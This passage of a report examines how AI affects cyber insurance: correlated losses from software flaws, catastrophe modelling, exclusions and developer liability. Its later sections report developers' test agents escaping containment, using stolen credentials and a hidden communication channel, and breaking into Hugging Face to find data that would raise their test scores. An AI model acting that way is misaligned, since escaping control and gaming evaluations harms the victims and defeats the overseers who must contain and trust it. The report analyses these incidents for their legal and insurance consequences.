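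The maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21. The same day, the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, issued a warning, and Wikipedia and some European government websites went offline, according to Sellers's *NSA warns of critical website flaw* (2026). Amazon had already seen attempts to use the flaws on October 17, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026).

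Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the following day (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Banks and airlines in Japan took services offline as a precaution.

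Jones reports in *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell* (2026) that the rating agency AM Best described the flaws as the kind of systemic scenario that "has long worried cyber insurers", and that CyberCube called them a "watershed moment". The danger went beyond websites because, as CyberCube pointed out, manufacturers also build PHP into products whose owners can't fix it and may not know it is there (Howard, *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*, 2026). The wholesaler could have PHP in its web shop, its firewall, or both.

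But there were few break-ins. On October 26 the security company Sophos said the flaws had not yet led to mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the statement because they couldn't confirm how the intruder got in. An insurer counting its losses from the PHP flaws would often have the same difficulty.

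Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that by October 29 the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks, and another company, Dream, had described a campaign that broke into 24 firewalls. Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese group. On November 4 Hinton (2026) wrote in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* that claims had still not arrived in volume. By early December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

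The best explanation for the lack of a mass loss is that the flaws were hard to exploit. Tiago Henriques, Coalition's chief underwriting officer, says crashing a server takes an afternoon, but taking control of it can take weeks or months. Modern systems load each program at random places in memory, so an attacker who wants to run commands has to work out where everything is. PHP also exists in many versions, which different suppliers build and configure differently, so an attack that works on one combination fails on the next.

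Dream's campaign shows how this affected a capable attacker. The group found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet and narrowed them to about 5,000. It then chose four countries and kept only the machines that matched its attack code, which left 240 targets. It broke into 24 of them. The reduction partly reflects the choice of countries, not just technical difficulty. Even so, the group needed code written for one product and a second flaw to gain full control.

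Fast repairs probably helped less. Moody's, citing the security company Bitsight, reports that only about a third of identifiable PHP installations run versions covered by the official fixes. Some suppliers make their own fixes for older versions, but many of the other installations must have stayed open to attack. If the flaws had been easy to exploit, attackers should have broken into many of them.

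The losses may also just be late. Henriques expects claims to come weeks after break-ins, because firms file them when they receive a ransom note rather than when an intruder gets in. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, Dream's attackers only installed a backdoor. AM Best warned that criminals might wait before acting. Coalition sells the monitoring that firms would want if this is right, and every quiet month makes a large wave less likely. But the firewalls are direct evidence that some intruders were waiting.

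Moody's expects losses to emerge at different times for different victims, with a longer run of individual break-ins at small businesses. That would suit insurers much better than the shared event in the example. If 2,000 firms claimed over three years instead of in one weekend, the insurer could raise premiums along the way and use them to pay some of the claims. The total loss might be the same, but the insurer would need much less capital.

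Some of the cost came from the precautions. A bank that takes its services offline loses business even if nobody attacks it. If insurers have to pay for shutdowns like that, a serious warning about widely used software could cause losses at many firms at once without any break-ins.

### How AI could change the correlation

The PHP flaws were hard to use partly because adapting an attack takes skilled labour, and AI reduces the amount needed. Suppose vulnerable servers are spread evenly over 50 configurations and a specialist needs three weeks to adapt an attack to each. Adapting it to all 50 takes nearly three years, and most owners will have replaced or fixed their machines by then. If a model cuts the work to one working day per configuration, the specialist finishes in ten weeks.

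There is evidence that AI is making attacks faster to build. OffSec, a security training company, says that researchers at the security firm Wiz used AI to build a working PHP attack in a week, a task that once took a top team months. Matt Suiche, a researcher at the start-up Tolmo, said his team built one in less than a day. Trail of Bits, another security firm, has an unreleased attack that it calls "production-grade". Dream's investigators found signs that the firewall attackers had used Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but not how much the models had helped.

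A July 2026 flaw in WordPress, the software behind hundreds of millions of websites, was much easier to exploit. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) describes how its researchers found the flaw with an OpenAI model in about ten hours, for about $25 of computing. WordPress released a fix on Friday, July 17. By Sunday the security firm VulnCheck had verified more than two dozen working demonstrations of an attack, and by Monday criminals were using one, according to CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week*. The attack inserted commands into a site's database and didn't depend on where a program sits in memory, so it could work unchanged on many sites.

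How many firms an attack reaches depends on how quickly they fix the flaw. Verizon found that the median time to fix a flaw was 43 days for small and medium-sized firms. The table compares that median with a hypothetical one of ten days, which firms might reach with help from AI. Its figures are based on the assumption that firms fix flaws at a steady rate.

| Days until attackers have a working attack | Firms still exposed, median fix 43 days | Firms still exposed, median fix 10 days |
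|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 81% |
| 30 | 62% | 13% |
| 90 | 23% | Under 1% |

Faster repairs would nearly eliminate the risk from a flaw that takes attackers a month or more to exploit, but would do little against one they can exploit in three days. Many firms are also far from a ten-day median repair time. Moody's reports that the typical company it rates takes 87 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers are known to be using.

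The delay often starts earlier, with the people who write the software. In a made-up example, researchers using AI report 100 flaws a month to a volunteer team that can fix 40, leaving 720 unfixed after a year. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a mass attack in a given year, that backlog alone would produce one about every 14 years. PHP's two-year-old bug shows that a known flaw can go unfixed. On October 23 the project disclosed a third flaw, which still had no fix twelve days later.

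Attackers may also become more alike. Two gangs that ask the same model to examine the same program might find the same flaw in the same month, whereas two human experts would probably look in different places. There is little direct evidence of this so far. CyberCube's product specialists Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum make a related argument about defenders in *AI Catastrophe Risk*. They expect programmers who write code with AI to rely on the same libraries (ready-made pieces of code), so a flaw in one would affect more companies than before.

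AI can also reduce simultaneous losses, or add losses that are mostly independent of each other. A defender with the same model as an attacker may find the flaw first, and a fix protects every customer who installs it. AI can also increase ordinary, unconnected crime. *AI Wrote This Ransomware Crew's Tools. Stolen Passwords Got It In* (Hinton, 2026) describes a server that the ransomware group n0n had left open to anyone on the internet. AI had written the group's tools for about $7,216, and the files tied its operator to at least 23 organisations in 14 countries. Every way in that researchers could trace was a weak or stolen password. Attacks like these raise the average number of claims, but one firm's bad password doesn't endanger another firm, so they add little to the capital an insurer needs.

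Xavier Marguinaud, who heads international cyber business at the insurer Tokio Marine HCC, thinks insurers' models need no special adjustment for AI, because it mostly speeds up familiar attacks. Snape reports in *How AI-fueled cyberattacks could drive a new wave of risk clustering* that Marguinaud and a colleague see shared suppliers as the more important source of clustered losses. They have a good point about suppliers. Currat and colleagues note that three companies provide more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and each had a significant outage in 2025. But speed matters when a mass loss depends on whether the attack or the fix arrives first. The n0n case supports Marguinaud's view of AI, while the WordPress case counts against it.

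### What catastrophe models assume

Insurers can't estimate the cost of a mass attack from their own claims, so they buy catastrophe models from a few specialist companies, such as CyberCube. A catastrophe model is a long list of imagined events, each with a yearly probability and a method for working out which customers it would hit. The insurer runs its customer list through every event to estimate, for example, the loss it should expect to exceed only once in 200 years. Laux and colleagues build each event from a type of attacker, a method of attack, a technology that many firms depend on, and the damage that follows.

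A simplified version shows where the uncertainty lies. Suppose half of the insurer's 10,000 customers run the flawed software and each claim costs $150,000.

| Share of those firms on which the attack works | Share of these that attackers reach before a fix | Firms hit | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 25 | $3.75 million |
| 5% | 50% | 125 | $18.75 million |
| 80% | 10% | 400 | $60 million |
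| 80% | 50% | 2,000 | $300 million |

The flaw and the customers are the same in every row, but the largest loss is 80 times the smallest. An insurer can estimate fairly well what share of customers run the software by scanning from outside. The other two shares depend on how well the attack adapts and how quickly people react, and they are hard to predict from one past event. The PHP flaw seemed to fit the top of the table, while an insurer expecting something like WordPress would have chosen higher figures.

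AI could raise the first share by helping attackers adapt their code, and lower the second by helping firms repair their systems. CyberCube said in April 2026 that insurers treated AI as a "force multiplier" within their existing models and not as a separate kind of risk, according to Artemis, a reinsurance news service. If AI makes ordinary claims 50% more common, the insurer in the example pays $15 million more a year. If it moves a flaw from the top row to the bottom one, the insurer pays almost $300 million more in a single year. Multiplying all losses by the same number would miss this difference. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw* suggests that actuaries revisit how often flaws that hit many firms at once occur in their models.

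Since only a few companies sell these models, many insurers may also make the same mistake. If a popular model underestimates how fast attacks spread, the insurers using it will all hold too little capital and will discover this at about the same time.

### Berliner's tests

In 1982 Baruch Berliner listed conditions that a risk should meet before private insurers can cover it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives eight of them, and other versions count legal restrictions as a ninth. The table applies the eight to two kinds of AI-driven attack.

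| Berliner's test | Attacks on single firms | One flaw that hits many firms |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Mostly met | Mostly met |
| The insurer could survive the largest possible loss | Met | Doubtful |
| The average loss per event is moderate | Met | Not met |
| Losses are frequent enough to predict | Met | Not met |
| Insurer and customer know about the same | Partly met | Partly met |
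| Customers can afford an adequate premium | Mostly met | Doubtful |
| The limit is acceptable to both sides | Met | Hard to set |
| Cover is compatible with public policy | Mostly met | Mostly met |

Attacks on single firms are well suited to insurance. AI may make them more common, but an insurer can count them and change its prices. Criminals don't choose victims at random, but the choice is outside the victim's control, which is what matters to an insurer. The weak point is that insurers still can't see much of what goes on inside a small firm.

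With a shared flaw, the main obstacle is the size of the loss. If each of the 10,000 customers has a $1 million limit, the insurer has promised to pay up to $10 billion, 200 times its yearly premiums. No flaw would cost every customer the full limit, but nobody can say with confidence how much lower the realistic worst case is. The limit protects the insurer against one customer's very large loss, but gives little protection against 2,000 customers who each claim $150,000, because none of those claims comes near it.

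Berliner's tests don't include speed, but Insurance Journal's opinion article *The AI Boom* (2026) treats it as just as important as probability. The time between the discovery of a danger and the loss lets customers protect themselves and insurers reprice. Attackers were using the WordPress flaw three days after the fix, and most of the firewall break-ins that Dream found happened two or three days after the PHP fixes. An insurer can't change the price of a year-long policy that quickly.

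Leung and colleagues think the newest problem is that many businesses now depend on the same few AI models. A faulty update or an outage at one developer could cause losses for thousands of insured firms, even without an attack. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one firm, but couldn't easily price an AI provider's mistake that affected many. CrowdStrike's faulty update is a fair precedent, but AI risk is harder to assess. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but not what it uses it for. An insurer may know that 3,000 customers rely on the same model without knowing whether a day's outage would stop their sales or only delay their newsletters.

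An insurer can reduce its exposure by taking fewer customers that depend on the same product. That works for a rare brand of firewall but not for PHP or the largest cloud companies, which almost every small firm depends on in some way. For those products, the insurer has to hold more capital, charge more, or promise to pay less when many customers claim at once.

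## What policies pay when AI took part in the attack

An insurer that can't raise its price fast enough can reduce its cover instead. A policy lists the events that trigger a payment, and its exclusions and sublimits limit what it pays.

The table shows how much of the wholesaler's $335,000 ransomware loss the insurer would pay under five versions of the policy. The 25% share and the $50,000 limit are invented. In every case, the wholesaler loses another $60,000 from departed customers.

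| Clause that applies | Insurer pays | Wholesaler pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $310,000 | $25,000 |
| Unpatched software: customer bears 25% of the loss above the retention | $232,500 | $102,500 |
| Mass event: limit of $50,000 | $50,000 | $285,000 |
| State-backed attack: excluded | $0 | $335,000 |
| Attacker must be a person, but was an AI agent | $0 | $335,000 |

### Criminals using a model

If a gang uses a model to write its malware and breaks in through the wholesaler's VPN, the wholesaler should still get its $310,000, because most cyber policies pay after unauthorized access to the customer's computers. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports the view of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that cyber cover generally pays for ransomware and data breaches whether or not AI helped the attacker. Chubb's guide for risk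 managers similarly describes AI as "a multiplier of existing insured perils".

Coverage for payment fraud is less certain. Leung and colleagues note that if an employee sends money after a video call with a fake chief executive, one clause may cover the cost of responding, while coverage for the stolen money depends on separate crime clauses. Insurers and customers still disagree over whether an AI-generated message counts as a "direct" communication under those clauses.

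Some policies also pay less when the intruder used a flaw that the customer should already have fixed. Chubb has offered a clause that gives customers 45 days to install a published fix, then moves a growing share of the loss onto them. The median firm in Verizon's data took 43 days to fix a critical flaw, so nearly half would still have the flaw after 45 days. The clause wouldn't have affected victims of the first WordPress attacks, which began three days after the fix. It affects firms that leave old flaws unfixed, and attacks on them may become more common if AI makes it easier to try old flaws on small companies.

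Such a clause gives the wholesaler only a weak reason to install updates. About 31% of breaches begin with an exploited flaw. With a 2% yearly chance of a claim, the clause would cost the firm about $480 a year on average, even if all those flaws were old. The office manager who handles the updates never sees that figure, but a discount for prompt updates would appear on the renewal quote.

A limit on payouts for mass events has a much larger financial effect. In the earlier example of a flaw that strikes a fifth of 10,000 customers one year in fifty, full cover added about $3,000 a year to each premium, of which $2,400 paid for capital. If the policy paid at most $50,000 per firm in such an event, the insurer's extra loss would fall from $300 million to $100 million and the added premium to about $1,000. Each firm would save $2,000 a year and give up cover worth an average of $400 a year.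 The limit is a good bargain for a firm that could absorb another $100,000 of losses in a bad year, but many small firms couldn't.

The limit also reduces how much the insurer can reward customers for running safer software. It can vary an average of $1,000 per customer according to the software each one runs, down from $3,000 with full cover. A firm that replaced a risky firewall would therefore get a smaller discount, though the limit does not change the danger to the firm.

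Insurers were considering narrower versions of this limit in 2026. In Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), Jenny Soubra of Verisk, which supplies insurers with data and standard policy forms, said some parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations. Leung and colleagues had predicted that such limits would arrive well before any government program.

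### An attack attributed to a state

After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike action by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in a decision that became public in January 2022. It reasoned that insurers had left the clause unchanged for years although cyberattacks by states had become common, so a customer could fairly read it as referring to armed conflict. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023, and the insurers still fighting the case settled in January 2024.

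Since March 31, 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies in its market to exclude state-backed attacks unless it agrees otherwise (Clifford Chance, *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion*, 2023). Lawyers writing on JD Supra discuss the change in the context of the Merck ruling and the war in Ukraine. The exclusion need only apply to attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security, but the insurer must make clear whether it also applies to computers outside that state. Insurers elsewhere can use different wording, so if the same attack hits two firms, one may be covered and the other not.

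If the wholesaler's firewall had been one of the 24 that a Chinese group broke into in October, the insurer would probably have to pay under the Lloyd's minimum, because so few break-ins don't stop a country from functioning. If the same group had used the same flaw to shut down ports and hospitals across the country, the exclusion could apply, and the wholesaler would bear the whole $335,000 even though the damage to its own servers was the same.

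The exclusion therefore removes cover when many firms need it at once. This makes ordinary cyber cover cheaper, because the insurer doesn't have to hold capital for an attack on a whole country. But the insurer has no reason to estimate how likely such an attack is or which customers it would hurt most, and the wholesaler couldn't learn of the risk from its premium.

Someone also has to establish who was behind the attack. Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions* expects disputes over this and points out that the insurer bears the burden of proof if no government has named a culprit. AI may make this harder to prove. Investigators used to treat a skilled attack as a sign of state involvement, but Anthropic now thinks that skill no longer separates spies from criminals. A model developer may know more about the attacker than anyone else, as Anthropic did about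 the group that used Claude Code. But its account records are private, and a court would have to decide how far to trust one company's conclusion. Meanwhile, the wholesaler would still be waiting for its money after losing eleven days of income.

### A developer's agent with no human attacker

An AI agent could escape from a developer's test and break into the wholesaler's network without anyone intending a crime. Rosanes argues in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that most current policies pay only if an unauthorized human broke in or a human deployed malicious code. On that reading, the insurer would owe the wholesaler nothing, even if investigators and rebuilt servers cost as much as after a ransomware attack.

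Rosanes is probably too pessimistic about the victim's coverage. Many policies refer to unauthorized access without requiring that a person gain it. An agent that uses stolen passwords, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, has no more permission than a human thief would. American courts also tend to read ambiguous clauses in the customer's favour. A policy that defines the intruder as an "unauthorized person" leaves more room for dispute, and an insurer could remove the doubt by adding a few words. Hugging Face has not disclosed whether it made a claim, so there is no known outcome to go by.

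A loss caused by the wholesaler's own agent is harder to fit into a cyber policy. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws. The agent then exploits one of them and exposes sensitive data. Because the company gave the agent access, there may have been no unauthorized access at the start. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, says cases are harder when there is no conventional attacker and perhaps no misuse of passwords. If an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may also not consider it a cyber event, according to Claims Journal.

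If insurers refused to pay the victim of an escaped agent, developers would also face less pressure. An insurer can recover through subrogation only what it has paid. If it pays nothing, the wholesaler has to decide alone whether suing a large AI company is worth the legal fees.

### Exclusions in general liability policies

The best-known AI exclusions belong to a different kind of insurance, general liability, which pays when a business injures somebody, damages their property or harms their reputation. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional forms that Verisk wrote for these policies, available since January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes all three kinds of harm when they arise from generative AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told the same publication that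 insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them.

These forms make almost no difference to a ransomware claim, which a general liability policy would rarely have paid anyway. They matter if the wholesaler's chatbot tells a customer that a part can carry a load it can't, and a machine breaks and injures a worker. The general liability insurer could deny the claim under CG 40 47, and the wholesaler's cyber policy probably wouldn't pay either, because cyber policies typically don't cover bodily injury. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability insurance to small businesses in March 2026, but the owner has to know about the gap to buy it.

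Reports of insurers abandoning AI can blur the line between the two kinds of policy. In *Viewpoint*, an article about cyber insurance, Phillips (2026) mentions that more than 60 property and casualty groups, a category that covers nearly all business insurance, have filed to adopt AI exclusions. Phillips says that not all of them have put the exclusions into use. The filings show that insurers are nervous about AI, but they don't measure how many cyber customers have lost cover.

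### Two surveys of the market

In *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 16, 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, an American research organisation, looked for better evidence in the documents that insurers file with state regulators. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that some insurers exclude AI, some cover it expressly, and the largest group does neither. Customers with this silent cover may be paid, but they face a greater risk of a dispute.

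Romanosky and Robinson found the exclusions in the filings and identified the silent group by elimination. An exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley extends to employee training on AI and a company's public statements about it. By contrast, Coalition has since 2024 covered security failures related to AI and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes. Verisk's standard forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the AI exclusions. The filings also omit much specialist cover, which insurers can sell without filing their forms. RAND found no stand-alone AI policies in the filings, although several companies sell one.

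The study also examined public incidents and lawsuits involving generative AI. Of 713 incidents in one database, 599 (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits in another, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. The incidents and lawsuits were therefore mostly about different problems. Neither database is a good guide to hacking, and the wholesaler's attack would probably not appear in either.

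Leung and colleagues worked from public statements instead of filings. They listed 55 threats, from prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) to AI-enhanced phishing, and 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations.

| Position in public materials | Combinations | Share of those with any position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
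| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | – |

Leung and colleagues call their figure for cover an upper bound because the coders counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract might limit or exclude it. The figure also depends on the choice of products. Fourteen of the 26 were in the sample because they offer AI cover, and each counts as much as the standard cyber policy, whatever its sales. The figure therefore does not show that insurers cover half of all AI losses.

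The result also depends on how one reads the Verisk forms. Leung and colleagues counted the forms as excluding only three threats, but acknowledged that a literal reading could exclude many more. If the forms excluded 39, as Berkley's broadest exclusion does, the share of positions that grant cover would drop from 52.7% to about 49%. RAND's finding that silence was the most common position is compatible with this result, because RAND sorted insurers, most of which have never mentioned AI, while Leung and colleagues sorted products, many of which exist only because of AI.

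A follow-up by Leung and three colleagues compared the available insurance cover with 3,054 public incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but the researchers found no recorded incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Public incidents are a poor measure of claims, because a company has little reason to announce that its model has become less accurate. Still, a small firm is more likely to lose money to a deepfake than to drift.

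### How cyber insurers were changing their wording in late 2026

Most cyber insurers had not excluded AI. MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies in August, but Claims Journal found that insurers were mainly clarifying how existing wording applies. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh said underwriters saw the importance of a product that still pays after AI-related events. QBE says its cyber policies still pay when such an event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

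Hopkins (2026) observes in *AI-related risks* that cyber policies usually cover AI without mentioning it, because insurers wrote many of them before the risk emerged. Some insurers have since added AI by name because customers asked for it. Others avoid naming it, according to Insurance Business' *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*, because a list of AI risks can suggest that anything missing isn't covered. For the wholesaler, a broad definition of unauthorized access is probably worth more than a clause about AI.

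There were also signs that insurers were cutting back cover for AI losses. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reported in May that insurers had begun to put sublimits and exclusions for these losses into cyber policies. In Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026), Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally's company plans to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI, so it gains if they see a problem. Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026) reports that John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, warned in October that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

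A broad AI exclusion would remove much of a cyber policy's value. One count reported by CBS News linked AI to 84% of ransomware attacks. If an insurer excluded every loss arising from AI and could prove the link each time, the wholesaler would have cover for about one ransomware attack in six. In practice the insurer often couldn't prove the link, but it would have a new reason to spend money trying. The wholesaler would pay for a policy without knowing which attacks it covered, because each claim would depend on what investigators happened to find on the server.

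PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* cites research by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, which found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in silent cover and "largely unpriced". The company wants insurers to price that exposure separately and has a commercial interest in their doing so. The claim that the exposure is unpriced is only partly right for cyber policies. An insurer that pays for AI-assisted ransomware records the loss with all the others, and next year's premium reflects it even if nobody knows that a model was involved.

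CSIS accuses insurers of "regulating by withdrawal", because an insurer that excludes AI sets no standard that a careful business could meet to get cover. The insurer also collects no claims data on the losses it excludes. If it excluded mass attacks through AI providers for ten years and then wanted to cover them again, it would have no claims of its own to price them from. The firms that suffered those losses would have paid for them, and no insurer would have recorded the amounts.

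## Whether an insurer can recover its losses from a model developer

After paying the wholesaler $310,000, the insurer might use its right of subrogation against the company whose model was used in the attack. No insurer appears to have sued a model developer over a cyberattack yet. The best guide is American law on other kinds of harm, since the largest commercial developers and about half of the cyber insurance market are in the United States.

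### What the insurer takes over

An insurer using subrogation "stands in the shoes" of its customer, so any defense that works against the customer also works against the insurer. If the customer signed away its right to sue, the insurer cannot sue either. The time limit for suing, usually two to six years, generally starts at the customer's loss, even if the insurer paid much later.

Subrogation lets an insurer that has paid a claim seek repayment from whoever is responsible for the loss. In *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc*, Delaware Chief Justice Seitz (2026) distinguishes two kinds. The policy grants contractual subrogation, while courts allow equitable subrogation so that the party who should have paid doesn't profit from the insurer's payment. Cyber insurers usually write the right into the policy. They can also ask customers to sign over their claims,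 as the insurers in that case did.

The wholesaler keeps its own claim for the $85,000 that insurance didn't cover. If a developer settled for $200,000, many courts would let the wholesaler recover its full $85,000 first, leaving $115,000 for the insurer. A policy can change that order, for example by splitting the money in proportion to each party's loss, which would give the insurer about $157,000.

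An insurer also can't sue its own customer over a risk it covers for that customer. A large insurance group that sells cyber cover to wholesalers and liability cover to a model developer could end up insuring both sides of the dispute.

### Three attacks on the same wholesaler

The strength of an insurer's claim against a model developer depends on whether the damage was done by criminals using a rented model, by criminals using a downloaded one, or by the developer's own agent after it escaped from a test.

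The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is a real case of escaped agents. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents that OpenAI should have kept inside its research environment. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw.

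OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes another complaint, which alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were looking for data that would raise their test scores.

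TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had to review more than 17,000 actions. Commercial AI tools refused to help because they couldn't tell an investigation from an attack, so the company used an open Chinese model. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, says OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible and calls the known data loss "fairly benign".

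Other developers have had similar accidents. *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organizations during tests and a Meta model broke into one. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

### Duty and carelessness

Negligence is the usual claim for accidents between strangers. The insurer would have to show that the developer owed the wholesaler a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the kind of loss that courts compensate.

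People generally have a duty not to create unreasonable dangers for strangers, but no general duty to protect strangers from criminals. In Hamilton v. Beretta (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because too many steps separated the makers from the shooters. The developer of a downloaded model could rely on the same reasoning. The developer of a rented model has more control than a gun maker, since it can see how a customer uses the model and close the customer's account. A court might therefore find that the developer had a duty, at least from the moment it had reason to suspect a customer of misuse.

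Duty should be the easy part of a negligence claim over an escaped agent. The developer ran the agent for its own purposes, much as a haulage company runs its trucks, so it should owe ordinary care to anyone the agent could foreseeably harm.

Many courts judge carelessness by a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose isolating a test network properly costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 million break-in from 10% to 2%. The precaution prevents $1.6 million in expected harm a year, so a developer that skips it would be careless under this test.

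The same test can favor the developer of a rented model. If a stricter filter would stop $3 million of attacks a year but cost honest security testers $5 million in lost work, leaving it off is reasonable. Ignoring an account that has already set off several alarms is much harder to defend, because the developer could have reviewed it for a few hundred dollars. With a downloaded model, the insurer can usually challenge only the decision to release it. The insurer would have to show that the expected harm outweighed the combined benefit to all honest users, and the developer could reply that the criminals would have downloaded a rival's model instead.

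The allegations about Hugging Face fit the test well. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. Some security researchers blame a badly configured test environment. That explanation makes the breach less alarming as evidence of what AI can do, but it helps a plaintiff because a jury can understand a configuration mistake more easily than an unpredictable model.

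OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that every major laboratory had identified the same challenge. Following common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't prove it. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held that tugboat owners could be negligent for not carrying radios even though few tugs had them.

The developer's better argument is that it took all reasonable care and the agent escaped anyway. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Law360) whether negligence law can deal with harm that reasonable care can't prevent. Under negligence, the victim bears such a loss, which is one reason Weil and Porcaro want strict liability. In practice, though, jurors may take an agent's surprising behavior as proof of poor safeguards, as Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*.

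### Causation and the criminal's choice

The insurer must also show that the loss wouldn't have happened without the developer's carelessness. If criminals used a model, that depends on how much the model helped them (its offensive uplift), and average uplift figures may not be enough to prove it.

Suppose AI raises the number of claims in the insurer's pool of a thousand wholesalers from twenty to thirty a year. AI then causes ten of the thirty losses, but no victim can show that its loss is one of the ten. The probability that AI caused any given loss is one in three, and a civil court normally requires better than one in two. On those figures alone, all thirty victims would lose in court, even though the ten extra attacks cost the insurer $1.85 million a year. Statistics alone would be enough only if AI had more than doubled the number of attacks.

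Evidence about the particular attack could be more convincing. If account records showed that an amateur had asked a rented model for help at every step, a jury could reasonably conclude that the attack would have failed without it. The insurer would have a weak case if a skilled gang had used the model to write its emails faster. Its case would be easier to prove if the attacker were an escaped agent, because nobody else would have been trying to break in.

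A careless person is often not liable for harm caused by a third party's crime. The main exception is when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who leaves customers' keys on the counter can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar who uses them. A developer that ignored clear signs of hacking on an account would be in a similar position. It would also struggle to argue that the crime was unforeseeable, since the large developers have warned about AI-assisted attacks for years.

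Knowing in general that some users are criminals is a weaker basis for liability. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers because it hadn't plausibly alleged that they aided illegal sales by dealers. That case involved a claim of aiding crime rather than negligence, and a federal law that protects gun makers but not AI developers. Still, it suggests that courts may be reluctant to hold the maker of a widely useful product responsible for what its worst customers do. The connection between developer and criminal is even more remote when a gang downloads a model, because the gang may have modified it and removed its safeguards months after the release.

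When an escaped agent causes a loss, the developer has no criminal to blame. It might instead argue that the agent acted on its own, but a California law, AB 316, bars that defense. The developer can still dispute that it was careless or that the harm was foreseeable.

### Financial losses and the victim's own security

Even a careless developer may owe nothing if the victim lost only money. In negligence cases, American courts generally don't let people recover purely financial losses from someone they had no relationship with, because one accident could otherwise lead to claims from everyone whose business suffered. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove people from the neighborhood. The businesses could not recover because the leak hadn't damaged their property.

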